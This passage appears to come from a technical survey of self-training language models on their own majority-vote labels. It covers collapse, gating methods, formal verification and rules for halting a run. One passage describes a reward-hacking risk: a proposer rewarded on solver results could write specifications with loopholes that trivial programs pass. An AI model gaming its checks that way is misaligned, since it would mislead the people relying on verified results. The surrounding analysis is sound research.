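A perfect gate would exclude exactly the problems whose pseudo-label is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* tested one by comparing each majority answer with an answer key and giving the problem no weight if they differed. Training stayed stable with this gate but collapsed under ordinary majority voting, so wrong labels were necessary for the collapse in this experiment. Training on correct majority answers also made the model more confident, but it did no comparable damage.

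Since a perfect gate needs every answer, the researchers asked how far they could get with true labels for 20% of the problems. They ranked problems by how much a true label would change the update. If A is the list of advantages under the true label and Ã the list under the pseudo-label, the score is the length of their difference,

s = ‖A − Ã‖.

In the example with five votes for 12, two for the correct 15 and one for 9, the score is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight rollouts. If all the rollouts are wrong but don't all agree, the true label gives no update and the score is 2.83. If they all agree on a wrong answer, neither label gives an update and the score is 0. The rule therefore favours problems where the right answer appears but is outvoted, because correcting the label both removes a harmful update and adds a useful one.

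The researchers trained on DAPO for two epochs and used the majority vote for problems without true labels. Using the score to choose which problems got true labels largely prevented collapse, while choosing at random did not, even when the choice was limited to problems with wrong pseudo-labels. But the score requires the true answer to every problem, so this version tests the idea and isn't a usable method.

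CARE is a method for practical use that estimates the score with two small neural networks. Their inputs include the model's hidden states, the length of each rollout and the distribution of answers. The first network selects the problems whose pseudo-labels look most reliable. The second ranks the rest to decide which ones should get true labels, and CARE drops the others.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All three middle methods had true labels for 20% of the problems.

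| Model | Majority vote | Random choice | True score | CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

CARE did better than the method that uses the true score, which CARE only estimates, so better label choice can't be the whole reason for its success. The random and true-score methods train on pseudo-labels for the remaining 80% of the problems. CARE trains on pseudo-labels for only 25% of all problems on the two larger models and 10% on the smallest, and drops the other 55% and 70%, respectively.

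Two further results support withholding the reward on most unlabelled problems. The other selection methods improved when the researchers dropped all the pseudo-labels and trained only on each method's 20% of true labels. On logic puzzles, CARE with Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept no pseudo-labels and reached 21.0%, about the same as training with every true label (20.9%) and well above the plain majority vote (3.6%).

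Unlike a fixed threshold, the gate in CARE's first network can adapt as the solver changes, because new true labels keep arriving. But the method requests labels only for problems that the network classifies as unreliable. If the solver starts to make a new mistake on problems classified as reliable, no label will reveal it. Reserving a few true labels for randomly chosen "reliable" problems would expose such errors.

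True labels are also harder to get in self-play. DAPO already has answers, and the experiment reveals some of them, but when the proposer invents a problem, someone has to solve it before it can be labeled.

### Checking part of the work

An outside check can be useful even if it covers only some problems or some steps. For instance, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool to weight votes instead of passing or rejecting answers outright. In the example with five votes for 12 and two for 15, the right answer, 15, would win by 6 to 5 if the tool confirmed only 15 and each confirmed vote counted for three.

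Running a calculation can catch an arithmetic mistake but not a misread question. A weighted vote still produces a label when the tool confirms none of the answers, whereas a gate could leave the problem out.

A proof checker such as Lean can check every step of the reasoning. To use it, a training program would translate the question and the majority answer into a formal statement, look for a proof and withhold the reward if it found none. Lean is highly reliable at checking proofs, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its result applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. They cite one system that translates answers and then proves them with a precision of 84.5%, so about 15 in every 100 answers it accepts are wrong.

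In the earlier question about two people's ages, a model could overlook "in ten years" both when solving the problem and when translating it. Lean could then correctly prove that the answer to the mistranslated problem is 99, although the answer to the original is 109. A separate translator would help to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Failing to find a proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, because the proof may be too hard to find. This is a good reason to withhold the reward in such cases instead of penalising the solver. However, the gate will then tend to admit problems whose answers are easy to prove, which may not be the most useful ones for training the solver.

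#### Programs with formal specifications

Some problems are written in formal language from the start, so they need no translation. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a proposer wrote specifications stating which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver wrote a program in Rust, with any proof steps needed. A tool called Verus checked whether the program met the specification for every permitted input, which test cases can't establish.

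Verus is sound but not complete. It accepts only programs that meet their specifications, but it can reject a correct program when it can't verify the proof. GRPO would have penalised those programs, so Wilf and colleagues did not use it. They trained the solver only on accepted solutions, with at most one per problem.

They started with 274 problems translated from an existing collection and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. The table shows how often a single attempt passed Verus. The first set contains the starting problems, and the other two contain problems not used in training.

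| Training | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting problems only, with checks | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play, with checks | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play, without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without Verus to filter the solutions, self-play lost its advantage. The model did about as well on MBPP as it did after training only on the starting problems, and worse on the other two sets. But this compares a formal check with no check, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a gate based on the model's own signals could have kept.

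The specifications get much less scrutiny. A separate check rejects invalid ones, which made up just over half of the distinct specifications. But a valid specification can still permit the wrong behavior. If it requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Verus would accept that program, and the solver would learn from it.

Wilf and colleagues prompt the proposer with examples of earlier problems and their difficulty rather than training it to earn a reward, so it has no direct incentive to write specifications with such loopholes. A proposer rewarded for the solver's results could learn to exploit these loopholes, because Verus checks the program only against the specification the proposer wrote.

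## Halting the training run

Gates based on a model's own outputs let some wrong labels through, so accuracy can still fall after many updates. In most of the longer runs described above, it rose and then fell. A halting rule should end the run near the peak or identify which saved copy of the model to go back to. This is routine when there is an answer key, because a program can test each saved copy on problems kept out of training and keep the best one. Without a key, the rule has to locate the peak even though it can't measure accuracy.

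A training run can need halting even when its reward is reliable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming, using a grader that marked each program right or wrong. Training ran in ten campaigns of 20 steps. Accuracy peaked within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, and penalties for drifting from earlier parameters did not prevent this. Adding controls to the algorithm and to each campaign improved two of three runs, but one run still collapsed in its last campaign.

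### Why the reward doesn't mark the peak

The average majority-vote reward is the average share of rollouts that give the most common answer. It rises by the same amount whether the answer gaining votes is right or wrong.

In two experiments by He and colleagues, the vote reward rose to 1 or close to it, but only one run collapsed. The run that trained on only 32 problems did not collapse, and its reward approached 1. In the other, they generated eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates without refreshing the rollouts or rewards. The reward reached 1, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero.

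The gap between the reward and true accuracy is a better warning sign than a sudden jump in the reward, but measuring it requires an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues saw such a jump when their model collapsed. A program could detect the jump without an answer key, halt training, and return to an earlier checkpoint. But accuracy has already peaked by then, and the jump doesn't show how far back to go.

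In self-play, even the reward trend is hard to interpret. R-Zero's proposer and filter both favour problems that the solver answers inconsistently, so the solver's average reward can stay in the same range while the problems get harder and the labels get worse.

### Entropy, diversity and length

Entropy falls when a model collapses onto fewer outputs, but it also falls when training on an answer key makes the model more decisive. He et al. found that entropy fell faster with the vote than with the key, so a useful entropy threshold would have to distinguish a fast fall from a normal one.

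High entropy doesn't show that a model is safe either. In the same study, the base versions of a Qwen and a Llama model started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. When the researchers trained with self-certainty and raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, entropy stayed high throughout, but test scores were lower.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tracked four possible warning signs over 15 rounds of training with Qwen3-4B-Base: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's outputs and two measures of how varied the generated text was. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and fell from 43.0% to 28.9% by round 15. All four measures fluctuated, but none indicated the decline.

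A fifth measurement in the paper looks more promising. At five points in the run, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems and calculated the entropy over distinct solution paths. It was 1.89 at round 2, 1.91 at round 3, 1.85 at round 4, 1.54 at round 8 and 1.17 at round 15. The drop from round 3 to round 4 was too small to act on, but by round 8 the entropy was 19% below its peak, and accuracy had lost less than five of the 14 points it would eventually lose. A program could track this entropy on a fixed set of problems without access to their answers.

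Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems to compare four confidence rewards with a reward from running test cases. With the test-case reward, the model's score on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% at step 100. With the token-entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% at step 30, and with average log-probability, at 15.1% at step 50. Scores for all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the score with self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

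Between steps 10 and 100, responses under the confidence rewards shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition increased at least seventeenfold. A program could detect changes this large, but length doesn't reliably fall. Zhao and colleagues saw responses get longer when they trained a different model on entropy. Some shortening is also harmless, since responses under the test-case reward shrank to about 5,300 tokens while accuracy improved.

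Jin and colleagues recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, with a moderate number of rollouts and a high temperature. It is hard to specify how early, because the two peaks they report are 20 steps apart on the same model and data, and they needed a benchmark with test cases to find them. Stopping early also may not give later training a better starting point. When they switched from a confidence reward to test cases, the model did not end up significantly better than one trained on test cases from the start, although Zhao and colleagues had found a gain from a similar warm-up in mathematics.

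### How ATRI decides when to halt

ATRI, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, measures how much the training text changes from one round to the next. After each round, the program takes a fresh copy of a small language model, Pythia-160M, and trains it for one epoch on that round's problems and solutions. This small model, called the proxy, then scores the text from the next round. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the cost is

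ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σₖ log M(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁),

where M is the probability that the proxy gives to each token. Text that resembles the previous round has a low cost. The information gain of round *t* is

Cₜ = average cost of round *t* − average cost of round *t* − 1,

with both costs measured by the proxy trained on round *t* − 1. ATRI halts when Cₜ stays below a tenth of C₁ for two rounds in a row.

If the proxy fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. In practice, the proxy has already trained on the baseline text, so its loss can be slightly higher on new text even if nothing has changed. Training for a single epoch should keep this bias small, but any remaining bias would delay halting.

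In the 15-round run described above, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues say the decline began at round 9, but accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% by round 8.

The paper identifies this run inconsistently, first as R-Zero and later as the "vanilla" loop, which an appendix describes as an in-house system that compares answers with an answer key. The run therefore had an external check, so its early peak is weak evidence about self-play without one. A separate run labelled R-Zero peaked at round 9.

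The researchers also applied the rule to five other methods after the fact. STaR trains a model on its own filtered solutions, and SPIN trains a model to prefer reference responses to its own. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Method | Best round | Accuracy at best round | Round chosen by ATRI's rule | Accuracy at chosen round | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house loop | 4 | 43.0% | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
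| STaR | 9 | 45.4% | 6 | 44.9% | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 6 | 46.6% | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 7 | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 8 | 47.9% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 7 | 48.4% | 45.5% |

The rule never stopped later than the best round and lost at most 1.6 points. It averaged 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for running all 15 rounds and 47.0% for a conventional rule that used labelled validation problems. Of the six, R-Zero and R-Diverse are the closest to self-play without an external check, and both results are good.

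The comparison doesn't include a rule that always halts at the same round. Five of the six methods peaked between rounds 7 and 9, so always halting at round 7 or 8 might have done about as well. Choosing that round would require labelled runs, but the 10% threshold also came from experiments. Thresholds of 5% and 20% lowered the average over seven mathematics benchmarks by less than 0.4 points, and a threshold of 30% lowered it by 1.1.

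ATRI's rule was fairly robust to other changes. When the researchers resampled only a quarter of each round's data, the rule selected the same round in 77.6% of trials and was never off by more than two rounds. Matching text lengths and standardising the format did not change the round selected on the full data. The method added about 2% to the computation for an eight-billion-parameter model, but it needs a proxy trained on recent text. In a run that switched from mathematics to coding, the warning came two rounds after the peak with a proxy from the mathematics phase, and one round before the peak with a refitted proxy.

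### A loop that keeps making new mistakes

The information gain measures novelty, not correctness. Suppose a self-play loop produces four kinds of text. In one round, one kind makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each. In the next round, a different kind makes up 70% and the others 10% each. If each text counts as a single symbol and the proxy fits perfectly, the entropy is unchanged and the gain is 0.6 × ln 7, or about 1.17. If the dominant kind keeps changing every round, the gain stays at 1.17 and ATRI never halts, even if every pseudo-label is wrong.

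This could happen even if the loop only alternates between two kinds of mistakes, because the proxy learns only from the previous round. A proposer that keeps moving to new topics could produce the same effect.

The rule is better suited to a loop whose output becomes less varied. If the kind of text with a 70% share takes over completely, the gain is about −0.58, because the new text is more predictable than the old. ATRI would halt if this narrowing continued, but the gain is the same whether the remaining solutions are right or wrong.

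A change in correctness can also involve too few tokens to register. Suppose solutions are 300 tokens long and only the three tokens of the final answer change, with the proxy's loss on each rising by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.05. If the first round's gain was 0.8, the threshold is 0.08, so ATRI treats the round as containing almost nothing new, even though the changes could have corrected every answer or made every answer wrong.

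ATRI also uses the gain during training. It multiplies each rollout's advantage by that rollout's gain, or by zero if the gain is negative. An unusual mistake that wins the vote therefore gets more weight than a familiar one. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the halting rule alone added 2.3 points to the seven-benchmark average, and the weighting added another 1.1.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gain shows only that a text differs from the previous round. To select outside problems after the loop has halted, they add a second score that compares a proxy trained on correct solutions with one trained on incorrect solutions. In a loop without an answer key, "correct" means matching the majority vote, so if the majority is wrong, the score counts a right answer as incorrect.

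The paper also proves that a closed loop can't add information about the skill the model is meant to learn, so each new version contains at most as much of that information as the previous one. This limit doesn't show when accuracy peaks, because it also applies while accuracy is rising. Training can make the model's existing knowledge easier to use without adding to it.

### Model Collapse Step

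He and colleagues measure how long a model can train on the majority vote before it collapses. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. They propose it as a low-compute way to choose a base model, on the theory that a model that collapses later will gain more from training with an answer key.

The test covered seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, each updated on one problem at a time to speed up the collapse. They collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from training with an answer key. The number of steps before collapse predicted those gains at least as well as the gap between a model's success in 256 attempts and in one. Measuring it used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with the key.

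Three of the seven models failed by step 22, and the other four lasted past step 100. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. If so, the correlation would still be useful for rejecting weak models, but less useful for choosing among the strong ones.

In their cost comparison, He and colleagues list the measure as requiring no ground truth. Training requires none, but they define reward accuracy as the share of rollouts whose vote reward matches the ground-truth reward, so finding the step at which it falls below 1% requires the answers to the training problems. DAPO already includes those answers, so ranking models on it requires no new labels, but a self-play loop has no ground-truth answers for the problems it generates.

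Reward accuracy also falls below the 1% threshold too late for the threshold to be useful as a halting rule. A wrong rollout that gets no reward counts as a match, so in the earlier example with five votes for 12, two for the correct 15 and one for 9, reward accuracy is still 12.5%. It can fall below 1% only when a wrong answer wins the vote on nearly every problem and almost no rollouts give a different wrong answer. If a collapsed model answered 0 to everything and 0 were correct on 2% of the problems, reward accuracy would settle at 2%, above the threshold.

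A program could detect that kind of collapse without labels by counting how many different problems receive the same final answer. This check would detect the collapse late, and it would miss a model that gives a different wrong answer to each problem.

A model's stability ranking in one kind of training also doesn't establish when to stop another kind. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was the most stable model in one of He and colleagues' comparisons, but it deteriorated within 100 steps when Jin and colleagues trained it on code with confidence rewards.

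### Halting rules for noisy labels

Researchers who train image classifiers have a similar problem when some of the training labels are wrong. The classifier first learns patterns that hold for most images and later memorises the wrong labels, so its accuracy on new images rises and then falls.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) introduced Label Wave, which finds the turning point without any labels known to be correct. After each epoch, the program counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last few epochs and saves the model whenever the average reaches a new low. If the average then goes a set number of checks without a new low, training ends and the program returns to the saved model.

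The count falls while the classifier learns the main patterns. It rises when the classifier starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them also disturbs its predictions on other images. In the experiments, the count reached its first low point near the epoch with the lowest test error.

This disturbance depends on a conflict between the wrong labels and what the classifier has already learned. A majority vote produces no such conflict because its labels come from the model's own answers. In the earlier example, a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%. If the program samples one answer before and one after each ideal update, the two differ 67% of the time for the first update, 44% for the second and 22% for the third. The answers change less often as the wrong one becomes more common, so there would be no turning point for Label Wave to detect. Mistakes that spread from one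 problem to another might still cause a rise in changes, but not necessarily at the peak.

Label-free rules can also fail in classification when the errors follow a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a rule on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The rule stops training when the average of a measure peaks. This measure is zero when a prediction is completely uncertain or completely certain, and highest in between. With random errors, the rule performed about as well as established rules when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but much worse at 60% and above. It also did worse when every wrong label was the next digit up, and in those runs the peak came within the first two epochs. A self-play solver's errors are probably closer to these patterned errors than to random ones,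 because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Keeping the answers spread out

Training could instead include a reward for variety to prevent the model from collapsing. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large this bonus must be. A large enough bonus keeps the model's answers spread out, but if the bonus is too small, the model still eventually settles on one answer. For bonuses in between, the result can depend on how concentrated the answers were at the start.

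For one kind of smoothing towards equal probabilities, with ten possible answers, this middle range of strengths runs from 0.10 to 0.28. A strength of about 0.18 is enough to prevent collapse if the leading answer starts with 20% of the probability, but it takes about 0.27 if that answer starts with 40%. Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early, before training has strengthened the leading answer.

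A bonus that favours rare answers needs a strength *c* above 1/ln(G − 1) in a group of G rollouts, if the bonus is *c* times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. Near collapse, G − 1 rollouts give the majority answer and one differs. Each majority rollout gets a vote reward of 1. The other rollout gets 0, but its bonus is larger by *c* ln(G − 1), so it has a higher total reward when this difference exceeds 1.

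With eight rollouts, the threshold for *c* is about 0.51. GRPO makes the change abrupt because it rescales any remaining gap. The lone rollout's advantage jumps from −2.65 at *c* = 0.50 to +2.65 at *c* = 0.53. If the program adds the bonus after GRPO's normalisation, the bonus must be two to three times as strong.

A bonus of this kind doesn't depend on whether the rare answer is right. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a correct answer available but can't make it more probable than a wrong majority answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with the majority vote, the bonus prevented collapse and increased the share of problems solved within 32 attempts, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

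The earlier example shows why both can happen. Suppose the model has two problems, each with a leading answer at 40% and a runner-up at 35%. The leading answer is right on the first problem and the runner-up is right on the second. At these probabilities, a single attempt is right 37.5% of the time on average. After three ideal updates on the vote, the right answers have probabilities of 93% and 4%, which average about 49%. But on the second problem, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts drops from nearly 100% to about 73%.

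Varied answers are therefore no more likely to be right. They are more useful if something else can later pick out the right one, but without an external check the vote would still choose the wrong answer on the second problem. A bonus for variety also makes a drop in diversity less useful as a warning sign, because the model's answers can stay varied while training keeps rewarding mistakes.

### The cost of a small labelled test

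The alternative is to keep a small set of problems with trusted answers and use it only to decide when to halt. This adds an external oracle, but it requires far fewer answers than a key for the whole run. CARE used true labels for 20% of its training problems, or about 3,400 on DAPO.

Suppose a model's accuracy is known to be 80% and the program should detect a fall to 70%. It should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if accuracy hasn't fallen and detect a real fall 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of problems is

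n = [(1.645 √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

The program would halt if the model solved 80 or fewer of the 109 problems. Detecting a fall in the solve rate to 75% would take about 420 problems, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the size of the fall.

The calculation treats the starting accuracy of 80% as known. If the program has to estimate it from a separate set of problems, each set needs about 231 problems. Testing both versions of the model on the same problems takes fewer. If 15% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 122 problems are enough.

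Testing repeatedly requires more problems per test. If a program tested a stable model on 109 new problems after each of 15 rounds, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% equally among the 15 tests keeps the total chance at 5% or less, but each test then needs about 217 problems. The program can reuse the same 217 problems, as long as the model never trains on them.

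Label-free warning signs could reduce the number of tests. For example, the program could test the model only when ATRI's gain falls below its threshold or response length changes sharply. With a limit of three tests per run, about 153 problems would be enough. At least one of the three tests should be scheduled in advance, because a loop that keeps making new mistakes might never trigger a warning.

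The labelled problems also have to resemble the ones the model is supposed to solve. If the proposer moves from algebra to geometry, the solver could keep scoring 80% on an algebra test while learning wrong answers in geometry. To add geometry problems to the test, someone would have to notice the change and supply trusted answers.
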